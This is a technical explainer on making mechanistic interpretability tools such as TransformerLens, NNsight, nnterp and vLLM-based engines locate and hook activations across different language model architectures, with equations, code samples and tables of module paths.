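# Making interpretability tools work across model architectures

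## What an interpretability tool has to find inside a model

Interpretability tools for language models are programs that read, record and change activations, the numbers a model computes between its input text and its prediction. Activations differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights learned in training stay the same. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that uses such tools most, tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. Much of this work is experimental. A researcher runs the model, records an activation partway through, replaces it with another and measures how the prediction changes. The result is only meaningful if the activation came from the right place in the model. Making a tool work on a new architecture mostly means finding the same places in a model whose builders named or arranged its parts differently.

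### One token through a standard block

The common starting point is the decoder-only transformer, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Meta's open-weight Llama models both have this design.

A tokenizer first turns the text into integers. The embedding table then replaces each integer with a vector of length $d_{\text{model}}$, the width of the model. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and 12 blocks, according to Modular's tutorial *Transformer block*. For Llama, Hugging Face's Transformers library defaults to a width of 4,096, 32 blocks and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

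The embedding is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at that token's position. Each block adds to the stream twice, once from attention and once from a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Write $r_l$ for the stream as it enters block $l$, and $m_l$ for the stream halfway through:

$$m_l = r_l + \text{Attn}_l(\text{Norm}_{l,1}(r_l))$$

$$r_{l+1} = m_l + \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}_{l,2}(m_l))$$

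The normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size. It acts only on the copy that goes into attention or the MLP, so it doesn't change the residual stream itself. The stream at the end of the model is therefore the sum of the original embedding, every attention output and every MLP output.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. It runs in several parallel heads. In each head, three weight matrices turn the normalised vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The head compares the query with the keys of the current and earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

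$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

An output projection then mixes the $z_i$ of all heads and brings the result back to width $d_{\text{model}}$. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a larger width $d_{\text{mlp}}$ (11,008 by default in Llama), applies a nonlinear function and projects back down. After the last block, a final normalisation and an output matrix (the unembedding) turn each position's vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary token.

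TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a reference page of a widely used interpretability library, lists the shapes that these tensors (multi-dimensional arrays) should have:

| Tensor | Shape |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | (batch, position, d_model) |
| Queries, keys, values | (batch, position, heads, d_head) |
| Attention scores | (batch, heads, position, position) |
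| MLP hidden layer | (batch, position, d_mlp) |
| Logits | (batch, position, d_vocab) |

Here "batch" is the number of prompts the model processes together. With Llama's default sizes and a single prompt of ten tokens, the residual stream is a 1 × 10 × 4,096 array at every depth.

The first row of the table lists three different quantities with the same shape, so a tool that picks up the wrong one will raise no error. The same reference page contains an example of this confusion, using the name `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` for both the residual stream after attention and the attention output. By the first equation above, the two differ by $r_l$, which is everything the model had put into the stream before that block.

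### Module trees and hooks

Most open models run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. PyTorch models are built from modules, objects that hold weights and a `forward()` function to compute with them. Modules can contain other modules, so a whole model forms a tree. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) gives the example of a toy network whose attributes are `l1` and `net`, where `net` contains its own `l0` and `l1`. Calling `named_modules()` walks the tree and returns the dotted names `l1`, `net`, `net.l0` and `net.l1`. When a programmer keeps layers in a list, their numbers become part of the name. The path `model.layers.5.mlp` refers to the MLP of the sixth block, since the count starts at zero. The words in the path are attribute names the programmer chose.

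Hooks are the standard way to get at activations without editing the model's code. A forward pre-hook runs just before a module's `forward()` and receives the module and its inputs. A forward hook runs just after and receives the output as well. If a hook returns a value, that value replaces the input (for a pre-hook) or the output (for a forward hook) for the rest of the run; otherwise the computation carries on as before. Hooks run when code calls the module object itself. Code that calls `forward()` directly skips them, and PyTorch gives no warning. A hook stays in place until someone removes it, so a forgotten intervention carries over into the next experiment.

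The inputs and outputs that a hook receives can both cause trouble across model families. By default the inputs include only positional arguments, as PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* specifies. If a family's code passes the activations to its attention module as a keyword argument, a pre-hook there gets an empty tuple unless the user asks for keywords too. The output arrives in whatever form `forward()` returned it, which may be a single tensor or a tuple with the tensor as its first item. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a paper on a library that gives different models a common interface, reports that version 4.54 of Transformers switched the layers of Llama and of Alibaba's Qwen models from tuples to tensors, and that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Item 0 of the output used to be the activations of all prompts in the batch but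 is now those of the first prompt alone, so a hook that adds a vector to item 0 in place changes only that prompt.

A more basic limit is that a hook runs only at the start and end of a module call, so it can access the module's inputs and outputs but nothing that `forward()` computes in between. How much this hides depends on how the programmer divided the model into modules.

Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) includes the attention code for the model GLM, which is a close copy of Llama's. The query, key, value and output projections are modules, but the steps between them are plain function calls. A hook can therefore read the queries as they leave their projection, but not after the next step has rotated them to encode position. Nor can it read the scores before the softmax, because they never cross a module boundary. The attention module returns the attention weights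 alongside its main output, so a hook can record them there, but changing them has no effect on the prediction because the model has already used them. According to Dumas, even recording the weights requires eager attention, since faster implementations such as Flash Attention do not make them available.

The halfway stream $m_l$ is easier to read than to edit. The two additions in a block are ordinary plus signs, not modules, so hooks can't attach to them. A pre-hook on the second normalisation can read $m_l$, which is that module's input. But if the hook returns a changed version, the change enters the stream only through the MLP's output, because the block has already saved the original $m_l$ for the second addition. In the second equation, only the $m_l$ inside the brackets changes. A researcher who believed this hook edited the residual stream itself would misinterpret the experiment.

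Anyone who controls a model's code can add module boundaries where they need them. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes hook points, which are modules that return their input unchanged and exist only to provide a named boundary where a hook can run.

### Four uses and the locations they need

The simplest use of hooks is caching. The tool runs the model once and returns the logits with a dictionary of activations, each under the name of its location. It can cache any location that a hook can read, but memory limits how much it can keep. Storing just the residual stream after each of Llama's 32 blocks takes about 131 million numbers for a 1,000-token prompt, so TransformerLens lets users filter by name to keep only the activations they want.

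Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to find out which parts of the model carry a piece of information. A researcher might use "The capital of France is" as the clean prompt and the same sentence with "Italy" as the corrupted one. They cache the clean run, run the corrupted prompt with a hook that returns the clean activation at one location, and measure how far the prediction moves back towards "Paris". The tool must be able to both read and write activations at that location, and the location must mean the same thing in both runs. The two activations must also have the same shape, so the prompts usually need the same number of tokens. TransformerLens' short example replaces the entire residual stream after a block. In a standard decoder, this restores the clean prediction completely, because every later block computes from the stream alone. To find out where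 the information is carried, researchers patch something narrower, such as one position or one head, and repeat the test across many of them.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream during a run to push the model's behaviour in some direction. The vector often comes from the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. The addition has to enter the stream itself, so the natural place to make it is the output of a block, where whatever a hook adds becomes part of $r_{l+1}$ and reaches all later blocks. The input to a normalisation would not work, for the reason given in the discussion of $m_l$.

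The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, turns an intermediate residual stream into a prediction, as if the model had stopped at that depth. With $W_U$ for the output matrix, it computes

$$\text{logits}_l = W_U\, \text{Norm}_{\text{final}}(r_{l+1})$$

For this, the tool has to find the output of the block, the final normalisation and the output matrix. The method only reads from the model, so a mistake cannot disturb the run, but it can easily go unnoticed. If the tool leaves out the final normalisation or applies the wrong one, it still produces a list of scores over the vocabulary, and some of the top tokens may well look sensible. The method also assumes an architecture in which a vector from the middle of the model is the same kind of object as a vector from the end. The running sum in the two equations makes this plausible.

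### Two different problems

PyTorch accepts any attribute name, so uniform names would have to come from the people who write the model code. Hugging Face's Transformers library holds more than 400 architectures, and its maintainers decided early on to keep them separate. Under their "One Model, One File" rule, a user should be able to read all of a model's core logic from top to bottom in a single file, even if that means repeating code. One short function for encoding position appears in more than 70 of these files. The library standardises its public interface, such as argument names and the form of the final outputs, but according to Hugging Face's *Philosophy*, it keeps model-specific behaviour inside each model. The internal code has conventions too, but they have been loose. Hugging Face's *mlinter* (2026), which introduces an automatic checker for model files, acknowledges that every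 new model is a chance to depart from these conventions and that many existed only in reviewers' heads.

Old names are also hard to change. PyTorch saves a model's weights in a dictionary keyed by their dotted names, and code that loads the weights looks for the same keys. Modular wrote its own GPT-2 but still had to use Hugging Face's names inside the block so that the published weights would load.

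The two families show how far the names can diverge for parts that do the same job:

| Part | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| List of blocks | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` |
| Normalisation before attention | `ln_1` | `input_layernorm` |
| Attention | `attn` | `self_attn` |
| Normalisation before the MLP | `ln_2` | `post_attention_layernorm` |
| MLP | `mlp` | `mlp` |
| Final normalisation | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` |

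In each row, the two modules compute the same term of the same equation under different names, so a lookup table that translates one path into the other is enough. Errors here tend to be easy to notice, because a path that doesn't exist stops the program.

Renaming cannot fix a structural problem, in which a part does not exist in the new model or means something else there. Even GPT-2 and Llama differ in this way. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the token embedding before the first block, so a researcher can hook the single place where position information enters the residual stream. Llama instead rotates the queries and keys inside every attention layer, so a researcher who removes GPT-2's position embedding in an experiment has no corresponding vector to remove in Llama.

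Some differences fall between the two kinds. Modular's *Multi-head attention* explains that GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with one fused projection, `c_attn`. Llama has a separate module for each. No module in GPT-2 outputs the queries alone, so the tool has to slice them out of a wider tensor.

Newer designs add more structural problems, which familiar names can hide. A Hugging Face Transformers configuration can now assign each layer its own type, including full, sliding, chunked and linear attention. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss alternates full layers with sliding layers, where each token has access only to a window of recent ones. Under eager attention, a hook on the attention module records a matrix of token-to-token weights from either kind of layer. The model computes a near-zero weight on a distant token from the text in a full layer, but in a sliding layer the zero may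 only reflect the window, regardless of the text. Linear attention has no softmax over earlier tokens, so it has no such matrix to record. A researcher who wants to study attention patterns there must first decide what, if anything, should count as one.

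## Choosing how the tool reaches the model

Interpretability tools differ in who has to write the code that handles differences between model families. Developers can rebuild every model to a single design. They can leave the original code alone and let each researcher deal with its names, or they can add standard names on top of it. They can also attach the tool to an inference engine, which is software for serving models at high speed. No option fully provides fidelity (outputs that match the original model), uniformity (the same experiment code for every model) and speed together.

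### Rebuilding every model in one code base

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens, the library that Neel Nanda created, run models through a single transformer implementation called HookedTransformer instead of their original code. To load GPT-2 or Llama, the library rearranges the published weights to fit HookedTransformer and sets options for the model family, such as its type of position encoding.

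Since the library's developers wrote the forward pass, they could put hook points wherever they wanted. Researchers can read and edit the scores before the softmax, the rotated queries and the halfway stream $m_l$ by name. They can also run an experiment written for GPT-2 on Llama by changing the model name.

The drawback is that someone has to reimplement each new architecture's forward pass and check the result. In the release announcement *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the library's current main maintainer, calls this the biggest pain point of the old versions. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families, and requests for other models kept accumulating. Bryce Meyer, the previous maintainer, wrote on his Manifund funding page that version 2 supported 200 models.

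Every reimplementation can also differ slightly from the original. For Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the absolute error of the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision, which is higher than normal for the library. The router in such a model picks the experts with the highest scores, so a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert and make the outputs diverge much further.

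### Tracing the original code

The plain PyTorch hooks described earlier work on a new model as soon as its code runs. NNsight provides the same access more conveniently. The user opens a block with `with model.trace(prompt):` and writes ordinary Python about internal values. When that code reads `model.transformer.h[6].output`, it waits until the running model reaches the seventh block, then gets the real tensor and continues. The user therefore has to write the steps in the order the model computes them. An assignment puts a new value into the computation, and `.save()` keeps a value for later.

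NNsight accepts any PyTorch module, so its developers have to do very little to support a new architecture, but researchers have to adapt their own code to it. In nnsight's logit lens example, the key line is `model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(hidden))`, which uses GPT-2's name for the final normalisation and so fails on Llama. Researchers also have to handle the difference between tuples and tensors themselves.

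NNsight's `.source` feature reaches further inside a module than a hook can, to individual operations in a `forward()` function and in the functions it calls. For example, the nnsight documentation gives the path `attn.source.attention_interface_0` for the attention function that GPT-2's attention module calls. With such a path, a researcher can change attention weights before the model uses them, which a hook on the attention module cannot do. But the path depends on function names in the code, so a new release of Transformers can break it. `.source` also covers only Python code, so if the code runs all of attention in one optimised GPU routine, `.source` can reach that routine's inputs and output but nothing in between.

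pyvene belongs in this group too. Dumas describes it as a declarative framework for causal interventions, meaning that the user specifies which component to change and how, and the library carries out the change. Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, a paper on a framework that combines several interpretability libraries, class it with NNsight as an intervention interface for supported PyTorch models.

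The main advantage of this approach is that the outputs match those of Transformers as long as the settings match, because the original code produces them. It also runs at roughly the same speed. For models that are too large for the user's machine, NNsight can send the same trace to NDIF, a remote service that runs the model and returns the saved values.

### Putting standard names over the original code

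nnterp adds a layer of names to NNsight. A researcher writes `model.layers_output[5]` for GPT-2, Llama or Google's Gemma, and always gets the tensor, even if the module returns a tuple. Supporting a new family usually means supplying a short list of its module names.

The standard names cover only the inputs and outputs of blocks, attention modules and MLPs, and the attention weights where the implementation allows it. Dumas lists queries, keys, values, the MLP's hidden layer and the scores of expert routers as future work. Users can still reach these through NNsight, but they have to use the names specific to each model family. Dumas did not time nnterp separately, but argues that it runs as fast as NNsight because it is a thin wrapper.

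Makou and colleagues provide some outside evidence that this route supports detailed work, since their framework runs on nnterp and NNsight and mostly reproduced earlier results. They repeated part of a study of GPT-2 small that had identified the attention heads that help the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The same three "name mover" heads had the strongest effect, though another finding held for only two of the three heads they tested. In a second test, on LLaMA-2-13B, they added a "truth direction" to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. The effects were 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original study.

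TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, takes the same approach on a larger scale. Its new loading system, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face model itself. An architecture adapter maps the model's modules onto a small set of general components (embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and block) and attaches hook points with uniform names. TransformerLens functions such as `run_with_cache` then work as before.

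Larson gives two reasons for the move: support for new models was lagging behind the field, and any difference between HookedTransformer and the Hugging Face version could cause bugs. With the bridge, a new architecture needs an adapter instead of a new forward pass. Commit notes in *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, the TransformerLens code repository, suggest that adding an architecture now takes much less work. A single batch of changes, present by early September 2026, added more than ten adapters, and the notes credit Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as co-author.

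The bridge still contains some reimplemented code. It uses eager attention so that researchers can hook the attention weights, and for some designs it reconstructs part of the attention calculation. The commit notes describe a bug in one such reconstruction, which the developers found while working on GLM-4.7-Flash. The code read a setting that determines how the model rotates queries and keys but never applied it, so the reconstructed attention differed from the original by up to about 0.005. After they fixed the bug, the full model's outputs matched the original's exactly. Wrapping removes most opportunities for this kind of mistake, but a tool that adds hook points inside attention can still create new ones.

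### What TransformerLens users must now switch on

The change most likely to surprise users is that the bridge loads the raw weights, whereas HookedTransformer altered them during loading by default. HookedTransformer folded each normalisation's learned parameters into the weights that follow, and centred both the output matrix and the weights that write to the residual stream. These steps preserve the model's predicted probabilities and simplify some analyses, but they change the intermediate activations.

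If a researcher moves an old notebook to the bridge and changes only the loading line, the notebook runs without an error because the old hook names still work as aliases. But `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` now returns the raw residual stream, so a classifier trained on the centred version may no longer fit. Direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit into contributions from different parts of the model, may also depend on the old processing, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. Users can restore that processing by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. They can turn individual steps on or off, or pass `no_processing=True` to keep the raw weights with the old interface.

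Four loading options also disappeared in version 3.0:

- `n_devices` spread a model over several GPUs.
- `move_to_device` controlled whether the library moved the model to the chosen device.
- `first_n_layers` loaded only the first part of a model.
- `n_ctx` set the context length.

The loss of `n_devices` mattered most for large models, but by early September 2026 the repository included multi-GPU loading for the bridge. The new `hf_model` option lets advanced users load a model through Hugging Face with whatever settings they need, then pass it to the bridge.

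Users can stay with HookedTransformer for now, but the developers have deprecated it and plan to remove it in the next major version. According to a June 2026 copy of the TransformerLens contributing guide, they had also quarantined HookedTransformer's acceptance tests because of a problem in the automated test system, which left changes to its internals "essentially untested" at that level.

### Hooking a fast inference engine

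None of the tools so far is fast enough for the largest jobs. The interpretability company Goodfire describes one such job in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. It wanted activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. At 100 tokens per second, the job would take almost a year. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference engine, and reports 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could finish in about six hours.

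Engines like SGLang and vLLM are fast because of optimisations that remove or rearrange the values a hook would normally read. Fused kernels are the hardest of these to work around. A kernel is a GPU program that reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory and writes its results back there. Eager attention uses separate kernels for the scores, the softmax and the weighted average, so the full score matrix stays in memory between steps. For a 10,000-token prompt, that matrix has 100 million entries per head in every layer.

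A fused attention kernel does all three steps in one go. It takes the keys and values in small groups and keeps only running totals. For a single query, let $s_j$ be its score with key $j$. The kernel tracks the largest score so far, $m$, a normalising sum, $\ell$, and a weighted sum of values, $o$. When it processes a new group $B$, it updates them as follows:

$$m' = \max\left(m, \max_{j \in B} s_j\right)$$

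$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last group, $o/\ell$ is exactly the head's output $z_i$. The attention weight for token $j$ would be $e^{s_j-m}/\ell$, but the final values of $m$ and $\ell$ aren't known until the end, and by then the kernel has discarded most of the scores. The full matrix of attention weights never exists in memory, so a tool can't read or replace it.

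Other fusions cause similar trouble. For example, an engine can combine the addition after the MLP with the next block's normalisation. The block then passes on the old stream and the MLP output as two tensors, which a tool has to add to obtain $r_{l+1}$.

One workaround for attention is to save the kernel's inputs and recompute the weights from them. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM that stores queries and keys and later recomputes the attention of selected heads. If the researcher only needs the last token's attention, the plug-in can store one query per head and recompute one row of the matrix. This is enough to monitor a model for prompt injection, one of the plug-in's uses. Researchers can't use this method to edit the attention weights, because the plug-in recomputes them after the model has used its own.

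Ordinary hooks have a second problem in vLLM. The engine records its GPU operations as a CUDA graph and replays them without rerunning the Python code, so the replay skips PyTorch hooks, which are Python functions. Ko and colleagues' plug-in can use such hooks only in vLLM's eager mode, which turns off CUDA graphs (and is unrelated to eager attention). By default, the plug-in reserves memory for each layer and builds the copying or steering operation into the graph. Goodfire gave up CUDA graphs, which mainly help when a model generates text one token at a time. Goodfire only needed to process existing text.

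The tool must also keep track of which activation belongs to which prompt. Engines merge requests as they arrive, so the usual (batch, position, d_model) array becomes one long list of token vectors from unrelated prompts. They may also split a long prompt over several forward passes. When several GPUs share a layer, each may hold only a partial result until they combine them. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after this step, when every GPU has the complete vector.

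interp-engine, which Neuronpedia released in August 2026, packages solutions to these problems behind standard names. Neuronpedia runs a website for exploring model internals and built the engine on vLLM for its own services. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, claims 34 standard hook points across all supported architectures, including models with several residual streams. Lin also claims over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the announcement's demonstration on that same model, however, interp-engine was about 7 times faster. Throughput counts the work completed across many simultaneous requests, which may explain part of the gap.

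Other measurements come out nearer the lower figure, although they too come from developers testing their own tools. *vLLM-Lens*, a post from April 2026 about another vLLM plug-in, reports the time needed to generate 1,000 completions with OPT-30B while saving one layer's residual stream:

| Tool | Time relative to vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Transformers with hooks | 8.1 |
| NNsight's vLLM version (0.6.3) | 10.6 |
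| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

By these figures, TransformerLens took more than five times as long as Transformers. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM without any extraction, though according to the post, its developers had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same computing cluster. In a provisional test also reported in the post, a development version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. NNsight has since reached version 0.8.4, so its row is out of date. In *vLLM Hook*, a set of slides from IBM, steering the small model Phi-3-mini took about 25 seconds in Transformers and 2.7 in vLLM, which is a similar ratio. A researcher moving from Transformers to an engine should probably expect a speed-up of around ten times, and more in favourable conditions.

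Faster tools usually offer fewer access points. vLLM-Lens reaches only the residual stream, and users have to edit its source code to reach other locations. interp-engine is the exception if its 34 access points work as Lin describes.

A new architecture must first run in vLLM, and then the tool's developers must find the right locations in vLLM's version of the model. That version often has its own code, which raises the same fidelity problem as HookedTransformer. Small numerical differences from Transformers are normal, and mistakes are possible. vLLM can also run a model's Transformers code directly, which should make new architectures easier to support. For research on a model that a company already serves through vLLM, vLLM's outputs are arguably a better reference than those of Transformers.

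### What the coverage figures count

The tools' coverage figures are hard to compare because they count different things. All of these come from the developers:

| Tool | Date | Claimed coverage | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HookedTransformer | Version 2 | About two dozen families, 200 models | Models that fit the shared reimplementation |
| TransformerBridge | April 2026 | 48 architectures, 9,000 models | Architectures with an adapter, and published models that use them |
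| nnterp | 2025 | 16 or 21 families, over 50 variants | Families that work with the standard names |
| NNsight | 2026 | Any PyTorch module | Models it can trace, without standard names |
| interp-engine | August 2026 | 34 hook points, over 50 models | Standard locations, and models with checked outputs |

nnterp's paper gives 16 families in its abstract and 21 in its evaluation section, without defining a family. Its appendix lists 26 model classes that the developer tested, four of which did not yet have working access to attention weights. Gemma, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have separate classes, so the total depends partly on whether one counts them as a single family.

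TransformerBridge's total reaches 9,000 models because one adapter serves every published model with the same architecture, including thousands of fine-tuned copies. "Supported" therefore means an adapter exists and the model should load. During the beta, when the total was almost 5,000, Meyer called this "hypothetical support". Later versions have added to the list. Version 3.1.0 was out by early May 2026, according to depscope's *transformer-lens*, and the project supports more than 50 architecture families, according to a June copy of its description.

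"Verified" means that someone has run the project's tests on a particular model and compared the results with Hugging Face's. According to the commit notes, the developers tested the adapter for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts design only on a tiny model with the same architecture, and its logits matched exactly. They registered the 35-billion-parameter models with status 0, pending tests on larger hardware. Testing a tiny model can confirm that the adapter connects the right parts, but it is less likely to reveal problems with settings that only the full-size model uses, or errors that build up over many more layers.

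Lin describes a model as "validated" for interp-engine if the developers compared its outputs with those from Transformers and other interpretability tools. The comparison scripts are public, so others can repeat the tests. Anyone choosing a tool for a specific model should check that the test results include that exact model, since a list of supported architectures may name its family only because a smaller model in that family worked.

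### Matching the tool to the research

| Research need | Suitable way in | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an older TransformerLens study | TransformerBridge in compatibility mode | Reimplementation errors in the original study may not reproduce |
| Study a new or custom architecture immediately | Plain hooks or NNsight | Scripts depend on that model's own names |
| Run one steering or logit-lens experiment on many families | nnterp or TransformerBridge | Each family needs a name mapping or an adapter |
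| Edit attention weights before the model uses them | nnterp where supported, otherwise NNsight's `.source` | Needs eager attention and may break with a new Transformers release |
| Study a model too large for local hardware | NNsight with NDIF | Depends on a remote service |
| Collect residual streams from millions of tokens | vLLM-Lens or interp-engine | The engine must support the model |
| Monitor attention in a model that is serving users | vLLM Hook | Can read recomputed attention but not edit it |
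| Compare many internal locations at high speed | interp-engine | Speed and accuracy figures come from its developer |

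## Locating the layers in each model family

To attach a hook, a tool needs the module path of the part it will read or change. With an unfamiliar model, the simplest way to find the paths is to print the module tree. This doesn't require the weights, because PyTorch can build a model on its "meta" device, where every tensor has a shape but no data. Even a model that would fill several GPUs then takes almost no memory:

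```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoConfig, AutoModelForCausalLM

config = AutoConfig.from_pretrained("openai-community/gpt2")
with torch.device("meta"):
    model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_config(config)

for path, module in model.named_modules():
    print(path, type(module).__name__)
```

The output for the smallest GPT-2 includes twelve blocks, `transformer.h.0` to `transformer.h.11`, and everything inside them. TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Analysis Guide* runs the same loop on a fully loaded model and lists the names to look for.

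A few models can't be built on the meta device. The code for Apertus, a family of open models, reads a tensor's value while setting up the activation function, and a meta tensor has no value to read. TransformerLens has to patch that code before loading the model, according to its adapter reference page, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. For such a family, it is easier to load the smallest published model normally and print its tree.

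### Module paths in seven families

The table gives the usual paths in each family's language-modelling class, the version of the model that ends in an output matrix. Attention and MLP names are relative to a block, so the sixth attention module of GPT-2 is `transformer.h.5.attn`.

| Family | Layer list | Attention | MLP | Final normalisation | Output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | `transformer.h` | `attn` | `mlp` | `transformer.ln_f` | `lm_head` |
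| GPT-NeoX | `gpt_neox.layers` | `attention` | `mlp` | `gpt_neox.final_layer_norm` | `embed_out` |
| OPT | `model.decoder.layers` | `self_attn` | none (`fc1` and `fc2` sit on the block) | `model.decoder.final_layer_norm` | `lm_head` |
| Llama | `model.layers` | `self_attn` | `mlp` | `model.norm` | `lm_head` |
| Gemma 3 with image input | `model.language_model.layers` | `self_attn` | `mlp` | `model.language_model.norm` | `lm_head` |
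| Mamba | `backbone.layers` | none (`mixer`) | none | `backbone.norm_f` | `lm_head` |
| InternLM2 | `model.layers` | `attention` | `feed_forward` | `model.norm` | `output` |

EleutherAI's Pythia models, which interpretability researchers often use, have the GPT-NeoX architecture. Mamba is a state-space model, so each of its layers has a single `mixer` module instead of a transformer's attention and MLP.

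The paths for GPT-2 and Llama are the ones in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*. A new release of Transformers can move modules, so it helps to compare any family's row with the printed tree. Older scripts for multimodal models often use `language_model.model.layers`, the path before the maintainers reorganised those classes in 2025.

InternLM2 depends less on the Transformers release because its code comes from the model's own Hugging Face repository. Users have to pass `trust_remote_code=True` to run it. The repository's owners can rename a module at any time, so a script should request a fixed revision. Old remote code can also stop working when Transformers changes, and TransformerLens patches InternLM2's code for Transformers version 5 before loading it.

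Paths also depend on which class the user loads. If a researcher loads Llama with `AutoModel`, which leaves out the output matrix, the layer list is at `layers` instead of `model.layers`, because the part normally stored under `model` is now the whole model. The speech-recognition class for HuBERT, a speech model, puts everything under a `hubert.` prefix, so TransformerLens inspects the loaded model and adjusts the paths.

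OPT uses the name `final_layer_norm` for two kinds of module. Each block has one that normalises the input to its MLP. The logit lens needs the model's last normalisation, which is `model.decoder.final_layer_norm`.

A tool can often get the embedding table and the output matrix without using their paths. Models in the Transformers library have the public methods `get_input_embeddings()` and `get_output_embeddings()`, which return the two modules whatever their names. No method is equally reliable for the parts inside a block, so tools use one of the following four approaches.

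### A lookup table keyed by architecture class

The developer can write down the paths for each class and look them up when the model loads:

```python
PATHS = {
    "GPT2LMHeadModel": {"layers": "transformer.h", "attn": "attn"},
    "LlamaForCausalLM": {"layers": "model.layers", "attn": "self_attn"},
}

names = PATHS[type(model).__name__]
block = model.get_submodule(names["layers"])[5]
attention = block.get_submodule(names["attn"])
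```

TransformerLens works this way on a larger scale. Its `SUPPORTED_ARCHITECTURES` dictionary maps each Hugging Face class name to an adapter that contains the paths.

Since a person has checked every entry, the method is accurate for the models it covers. An unknown class raises an error immediately. The main drawback is that the table needs upkeep and can become inconsistent with the rest of the library. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* describes missing registration as the most common silent failure, where a developer has written a working adapter but the loader can't find it. The guide lists three files to update. One of them names the organisation that trains each family, so that the program that collects supported models doesn't drop an official release for having few downloads.

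A class name also doesn't fully determine the tree. The 350-million-parameter OPT model uses the same class as the other OPT models but has no final normalisation, so its path in the table leads to an empty attribute.

### Pattern matching over the module tree

Decoders keep their blocks in a numbered list, so a program can search for the numbers. The function below replaces the first number in each path with a placeholder and counts how often each resulting template occurs. It returns the most frequent template, and the shortest one if several are equally frequent:

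```python
import re
from collections import Counter

def guess_template(model, word=""):
    counts = Counter()
    for path, _ in model.named_modules():
        match = re.match(r"(\D+\.)\d+(.*)", path)
        if match and word in match[2]:
            counts[match[1] + "{i}" + match[2]] += 1
    return max(counts, key=lambda t: (counts[t], -len(t)))
```

On GPT-2, `guess_template(model)` returns `transformer.h.{i}`, and adding "attn" to the call returns `transformer.h.{i}.attn`. The same two calls work on Llama and on new models that follow either naming style, without a new table entry.

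The function's result depends on the search word. Searching for "attn" finds nothing in GPT-NeoX, where the module is called `attention`. Searching for "attention" works there, but on Llama it returns `post_attention_layernorm`, the normalisation before the MLP. That module's output has the same shape as attention's output, so a caching script would run without errors but save the wrong activations. A more careful version searches for both words and takes the shortest match. Searching for "mlp" finds nothing in OPT or InternLM2, but this failure is easier to notice because it causes an error.

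The other weakness is that a model can contain more than one numbered list. T5 has an encoder and a decoder, with the same number of blocks in the standard sizes. The templates `encoder.block.{i}` and `decoder.block.{i}` are also equally long, so the function returns the encoder because it comes first. In hybrid models such as IBM's Granite MoE Hybrid, only some layers contain attention, so the attention template is valid for only some values of `i`.

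### A renaming dictionary

nnterp gives every model the same short tree, close to Llama's. It has `embed_tokens`, `layers`, `ln_final` and `lm_head` at the top, with `self_attn` and `mlp` inside each layer. To get there from GPT-2, Dumas uses a dictionary with entries such as `"h": "layers"` and `"attn": "self_attn"`. An entry with a dotted path, such as `"transformer.ln_f": "ln_final"`, also lifts the module to the top of the tree. The original names continue to work.

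nnterp has built-in dictionaries for common families. For others, the user fills in a `RenameConfig` with the names the model uses. A first attempt for InternLM2, which isn't one of the classes that Dumas lists as tested, might look like this:

```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer
from nnterp.rename_utils import RenameConfig

names = RenameConfig(
    attn_name="attention",
    mlp_name="feed_forward",
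    ln_final_name="model.norm",
    lm_head_name="output",
)
model = StandardizedTransformer(
    "internlm/internlm2-1_8b",
    trust_remote_code=True,
    rename_config=names,
)
```

The names `tok_embeddings` and `output` could still cause trouble. InternLM2 calls its embedding table `tok_embeddings`, and nnterp's *Documentation* lists no `RenameConfig` parameter for the embedding. NNsight already uses `.output` for the value a module returns.

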